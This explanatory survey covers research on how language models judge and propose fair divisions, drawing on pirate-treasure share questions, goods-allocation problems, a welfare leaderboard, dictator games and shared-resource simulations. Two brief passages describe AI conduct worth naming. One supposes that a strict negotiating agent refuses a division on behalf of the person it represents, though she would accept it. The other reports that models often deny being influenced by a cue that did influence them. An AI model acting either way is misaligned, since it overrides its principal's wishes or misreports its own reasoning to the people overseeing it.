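*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 150 people who answered questions about such shares in 2024. In each question, the participant is one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. For example, a pirate who values the whole treasure at $236 gets a trophy and a jacket together worth $73, more than a quarter of the total.

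Each of the 150 people answered ten questions. For every model, Han and colleagues paired each person with a simulated participant that got the same questions in the same order. Some participants said whether their share was acceptable. Others could keep it or swap with another pirate, and the researchers counted keeping it as judging it fair. The questions also differed in whether participants saw how the other pirates had split the remaining items, and whether they knew what those pirates' shares were worth to them.

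Of the seven main models, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra was from 2026. The table shows how often people and four of the models treated a share as fair. For the three relaxed criteria, Han and colleagues chose shares that fell short of a stricter criterion.

| | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | Proportional up to one good | Envy-free up to one good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 66% | 46% | 48% | 39% |
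| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 97% | 64% | 19% | 21% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82% | 58% | 42% | 42% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 48% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100% | 47% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4% |

People and models rank the criteria in much the same way, but most of the models are stricter. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted every envy-free share and almost none that met only a relaxed criterion. DeepSeek-70B's acceptance rates were closest to people's.

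The swap questions exaggerate the models' attachment to envy-freeness. A pirate who cared only about treasure, not fairness, would keep a share exactly when no other share was worth more, so the study would record this pirate as a strict believer in envy-freeness. The questions about whether a share is acceptable are better evidence, and they also show that GPT-5.6-Terra is strict. When participants could see all the shares, people accepted theirs 73 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 30 per cent.

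A strict model may refuse a share that the person it acts for would accept. If Ben and Carla will agree only to a division that gives Anna the rug and the lamp, she might well accept it, since people accepted about half of such shares. An agent as strict as GPT-5.6-Terra would almost certainly refuse on her behalf, and the objects might stay in storage.

### Agreement with people who disagree

The models matched between 55 per cent (DeepSeek-R1) and 67 per cent (Phi-4) of the individual human answers, and GPT-5.6-Terra matched 61 per cent. Models with more advanced reasoning did not match human answers more often. Models and people agreed most when a share was very small or worth more than half the treasure, and people also agreed most with one another in those cases.

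A model can score low even if it reflects people's opinions accurately. Since 46 per cent of people accepted the maximin shares, a model that always refuses them matches 54 per cent of the answers. A model that accepted 46 per cent of them at random would reproduce the division of opinion exactly but match only about 50 per cent of the answers. The measure therefore favours a model that always gives the majority answer over one that reflects both views.

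Han and colleagues also fine-tuned Phi-4 and Gemma-3-27B on 1,190 of the human answers and tested them on another 310. Phi-4's agreement with the human answers rose from 46 to 73 per cent. But when shown every share and asked whether its own was acceptable, it went from mostly answering no to always answering yes. Gemma's agreement fell from 56 to 50 per cent, with the largest losses on the swap questions. Han and colleagues conclude that the training taught the models to imitate the most common answer, and that the available data sets are too small to teach anything better. Lu and colleagues changed GPT-4o's play with only 400 examples, but each had a single correct answer.

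The size of the data set may be only part of the explanation. Han and colleagues set open models such as Phi-4 to give their most probable answer. On the questions where Phi-4 always answered yes, a majority of people had accepted each kind of share. With this setting, even a model that had learned exactly how opinion was divided would have answered yes every time. The probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" would show whether it had learned more than the majority view.

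### Swaps that help or hurt someone

In one version of the swap question, participants knew what each share was worth to its owner and what their own share was worth to the other pirates, so they could tell whether a swap would help or hurt the pirate they swapped with. The table shows how often they made each kind of swap when it was possible.

| Who benefits | People | GPT-5.6-Terra | DeepSeek-R1 |
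|---|---|---|---|
| Both pirates | 48% | 85% | 85% |
| Only the participant | 72% | 99% | 35% |
| Only the other pirate | 17% | 0% | 0% |

All seven models made at least 80 per cent of the mutually beneficial swaps. Six never made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, and Gemma did so in 2 per cent of cases. But the models were not uniformly more selfish than people. Four made almost every swap that benefited only themselves, while DeepSeek-R1 made about half as many of these swaps as people did.

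Han and colleagues interpret people's self-sacrificing swaps as a sign of concern for others, but some could be mistakes. People passed up more than half of the swaps that would have benefited both sides, which suggests that many people did not work through all the numbers. The 17 per cent also appears to come from only about 40 questions, so it may represent as few as seven swaps.

### The standard comes from the question

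To find out why the models answered as they did, Han and colleagues had another language model read the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4 and label the main criterion in each answer. The criterion depended mostly on the question:

| Question | Main criterion in the models' reasoning |
|---|---|
| Is your share acceptable? (only their own share visible) | Proportionality, in 75 to 100% of answers |
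| Is your share acceptable? (all shares and everyone's values visible) | Envy-freeness, in 56 to 95% |
| Keep your share or swap? | Their own payoff, in 65 to 97%, unless the division was envy-free |

A second language model agreed with 77.5 per cent of the labels, though that model was DeepSeek-R1, which was partly labelling its own reasoning.

When a hospital uses a model to check next month's shifts, it chooses a standard of fairness, perhaps without noticing, by deciding what to ask and what information to include. If it asks whether each nurse's shifts are acceptable and includes only that nurse's schedule, the model will probably check for an equal share of the good shifts. If it includes everyone's schedule and preferences, the model may instead check for envy, meaning whether the nurse would prefer a colleague's schedule. If it asks whether the nurse would swap, the model may consider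 only what that nurse would gain.

Changing the question can also have opposite effects on models and people. People treated their share as fair 73 per cent of the time when asked if it was acceptable and 31 per cent when offered a swap. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 25 and 46 per cent.

Han and colleagues report that changing the story by replacing the pirates with siblings, competitors or refugees mattered much less. In one exception, Phi-4 accepted every proportional share of pirate treasure but only 27 per cent of proportional shares of disaster relief when it could see only its own share. Instructions about character also had odd effects. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could see only its own share, it normally accepted every share worth more than half the total, but it accepted only 37 per cent of them after the researchers told it that it was generous. It may have rejected the rest because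 they left so little for the others.

Han and colleagues recommend treating the wording as part of a system's design and having the model report which criterion it applied. The report would help a designer spot a mismatch, but the designer shouldn't rely on it alone, because models tested by Blandfort and colleagues often denied that a cue had influenced them when it had.

### When the model does the dividing

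The pirate questions put the model in the position of someone receiving a share. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, made it the person who divides. They gave four models from 2024 ten problems from an earlier questionnaire study of people, 100 times each, and asked for the fairest division. One problem has three people, three items and 5 units of money:

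| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If the three people get items A, B and C, their shares are worth 45, 40 and 45 to them. Giving the money to person 2 makes everyone equally well off, at 45, but person 3 values item A at 50 and so envies person 1. Giving the money to person 3 instead removes the envy but leaves the three with 45, 40 and 50. The total is 135 either way, so the choice is only between equality and envy-freeness.

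In the earlier study, 55 per cent of people chose the equal division and 13 per cent chose the envy-free one. GPT-4o proposed the equal division in 8 per cent of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2 per cent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never did. Only Gemini proposed the envy-free division, in 4 per cent of its answers.

These results could mean that the models don't value equality or that they can't find equal divisions. To test which, Hosseini and Khanna listed four or five possible divisions and asked the models to choose the fairest. GPT-4o then chose the perfectly equal one more than 60 per cent of the time in every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in over 70 per cent of its answers overall. Gemini and Llama still chose it less than 2 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and Claude therefore seem to struggle mainly with finding equal divisions. The models' explanations show that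 they usually hand out items one at a time to whoever values them highly, which rarely produces an equal division. A designer who wants equal shares could have ordinary software generate the options and let the model choose.

Cookson and colleagues studied the search on a larger scale, giving GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tens of thousands of problems. They measured how close each division came to the largest possible total benefit and to envy-freeness up to one good. An envy score of 35 per cent means that, on average, the person with most reason for envy valued their own share at 35 per cent of someone else's share with its best item removed.

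| | Share of the largest possible total | Envy score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Algorithm that maximises the product of benefits | 86% | 100% |

The models were told only to be fair, yet their divisions scored high on the total and low on envy. The algorithm uses the product rule from the food charity example. Its total is 6 to 8 points lower than the models', but nobody envies anyone by more than one item.

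Part of the gap may come from how Cookson and colleagues generated the problems. They let some people's values add up to more than twice as much as others', so maximising total value favours people with larger numbers. The models created less envy in comparable problems from Spliddit, a website for dividing goods, where everyone's values add up to 1,000. Anyone who uses a language model to divide goods should therefore put people's values on the same scale first, or people can get more by reporting bigger numbers.

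Models, then, tend to insist on envy-free divisions when they are recipients, but often create envy when they are allocators. The studies tested different models, so possibly no single model does both. If one does, then as Anna's negotiator it could reject a division that it would propose as a mediator.

Cookson and colleagues found that the best way to get a model to meet a particular criterion was to state it as a mathematical goal and leave out the word "fairness", because that word lets the model mix in other ideas of what is fair. With this kind of prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini created less envy in the hardest problems, but Claude still favoured the total. Someone who can state the goal mathematically can often use an ordinary algorithm that is guaranteed to meet it. A language model may be more useful for turning people's descriptions of what they want into the numbers the algorithm needs.

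### Unequal without being efficient

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* tests a longer series of decisions. A model hands out tasks, which stand for job opportunities, to 12 recipients of differing ability over about 100 rounds. The recipients are smaller language models, so nobody benefits from the work. Return is the number of successful tasks divided by their cost, and equality is 1 minus the Gini index of the number of tasks each recipient gets. The score is return multiplied by equality. The benchmark covers 20 models, none from 2026, and some simple rules for comparison.

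| Allocator | Equality | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning (worst model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| One of those with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Most of the models seemed to put output ahead of equality, but comparing them with the simple rules suggests that they were just poor at allocating goods. The last rule earned a return of 122, while no model got above 70, far short of the output that might have justified the inequality. Random choice scored higher than 15 of the 20 models.

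One reason is that each recipient came with a rating from a public chatbot leaderboard. Several leading models kept giving tasks to highly rated recipients even when those recipients' results were mediocre. The simulation also kept only the last three turns of history in the prompt, which may have made it harder for the models to learn which recipients performed well.

The allocations were easy to shift. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of explanation, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its return rose. They also threatened ten of the models with penalties for inequality, or promised them rewards for equal treatment. Each approach raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered the return by 6 to 7 points. Claude Sonnet 4 reacted most strongly to the threat. Its equality score rose from 0.49 to 0.72 and its return fell from 69 to 51. Moral arguments for fairness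 had much weaker effects. The threats, promises and moral arguments all pushed towards equality, so we can't tell how easily similar prompts could push the models the other way.

### Instructions that aren't about sharing

Most companies that use a language model give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before anything the user writes. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested whether these instructions affect how generous a model is even when they are not about dividing money. They used the dictator game, in which one player decides alone how to split a sum with another. An earlier review of such experiments found that people give away about 28 per cent on average.

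The eight models, all from before 2026, most often split the money equally. Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference. But when Einwiller and colleagues used a long system prompt written for DeepSeek's chatbot, several models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, gave away much more. A prompt written for Grok had a similar effect on some of them, while one written for Claude changed little. Gemini also gave away far more when the currency was called "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin".

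These gifts are weak evidence of generosity, because the money was imaginary and a model has no use for it. But that alone doesn't explain the gifts, since the pirates' treasure was also imaginary and the models almost never gave any of it up. The difference may come from the wording of the tasks. A model told to "decide how to distribute" money may act as a fair judge, while one told to "keep or swap" may look for the better deal. The same company could therefore get a generous agent in one product and a hard bargainer in another.

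### Groups of models sharing a resource

When several models draw on the same resource, no single model decides how it is divided. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) studies this with a simulation called GovSim. Its agents fish in a shared lake, graze sheep on a common pasture or run factories that pollute. In the fishing version, they choose their catches privately each month and then talk. If they take too much, the fish stock collapses permanently.

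Suppose five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish, and the fish they leave double by the next month, up to 100 tons. If each takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills and each catches 120 tons in a year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and they never catch anything again. Piatti and colleagues point out that even a selfish agent has to leave some fish if it cares about future catches.

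Better reasoning could either help these agents or make them free-ride more. The two small reasoning models that Lu and colleagues tested almost never cooperated first in a prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that they might overfish. But each player moved only once in that game, so foresight was of little use. In the lake scenario, an agent that can work out next year's stock has a reason to hold back that a short-sighted one would miss.

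Planning ahead can also end cooperation if the agents know when the game ends. In the last month, a selfish agent has no reason to leave anything. In the month before, a ton left in the lake becomes two, but five agents share them, so the agent who left it gets back only 0.4 tons. That agent gains more by taking the ton, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. To test whether reasoning models free-ride more, researchers would therefore have to vary what the models are told about when the game ends, and compare the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

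Researchers still use GovSim, but not always with new models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to study how relationships between agents affect cooperation. It tests GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, all released before 2026. Every agent in a team runs on the same model, which makes the effect of the relationships easier to isolate. But this leaves out a situation that is likely in practice, where one company's cautious agent shares a resource with another company's greedy one.

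The wording of the prompt matters here too. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) suggests that agents may fail to cooperate because they can't predict the long-term effects of their catches. Its remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling each agent that the stock will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a certain amount, which would be 10 tons in the example above. With this sentence, a *homo moralis* agent can work out what its payoff would be if everyone acted as it does. A selfish agent can believe the warning and still take more than 10 tons, because it also knows that the other agents have read it and may hold back.
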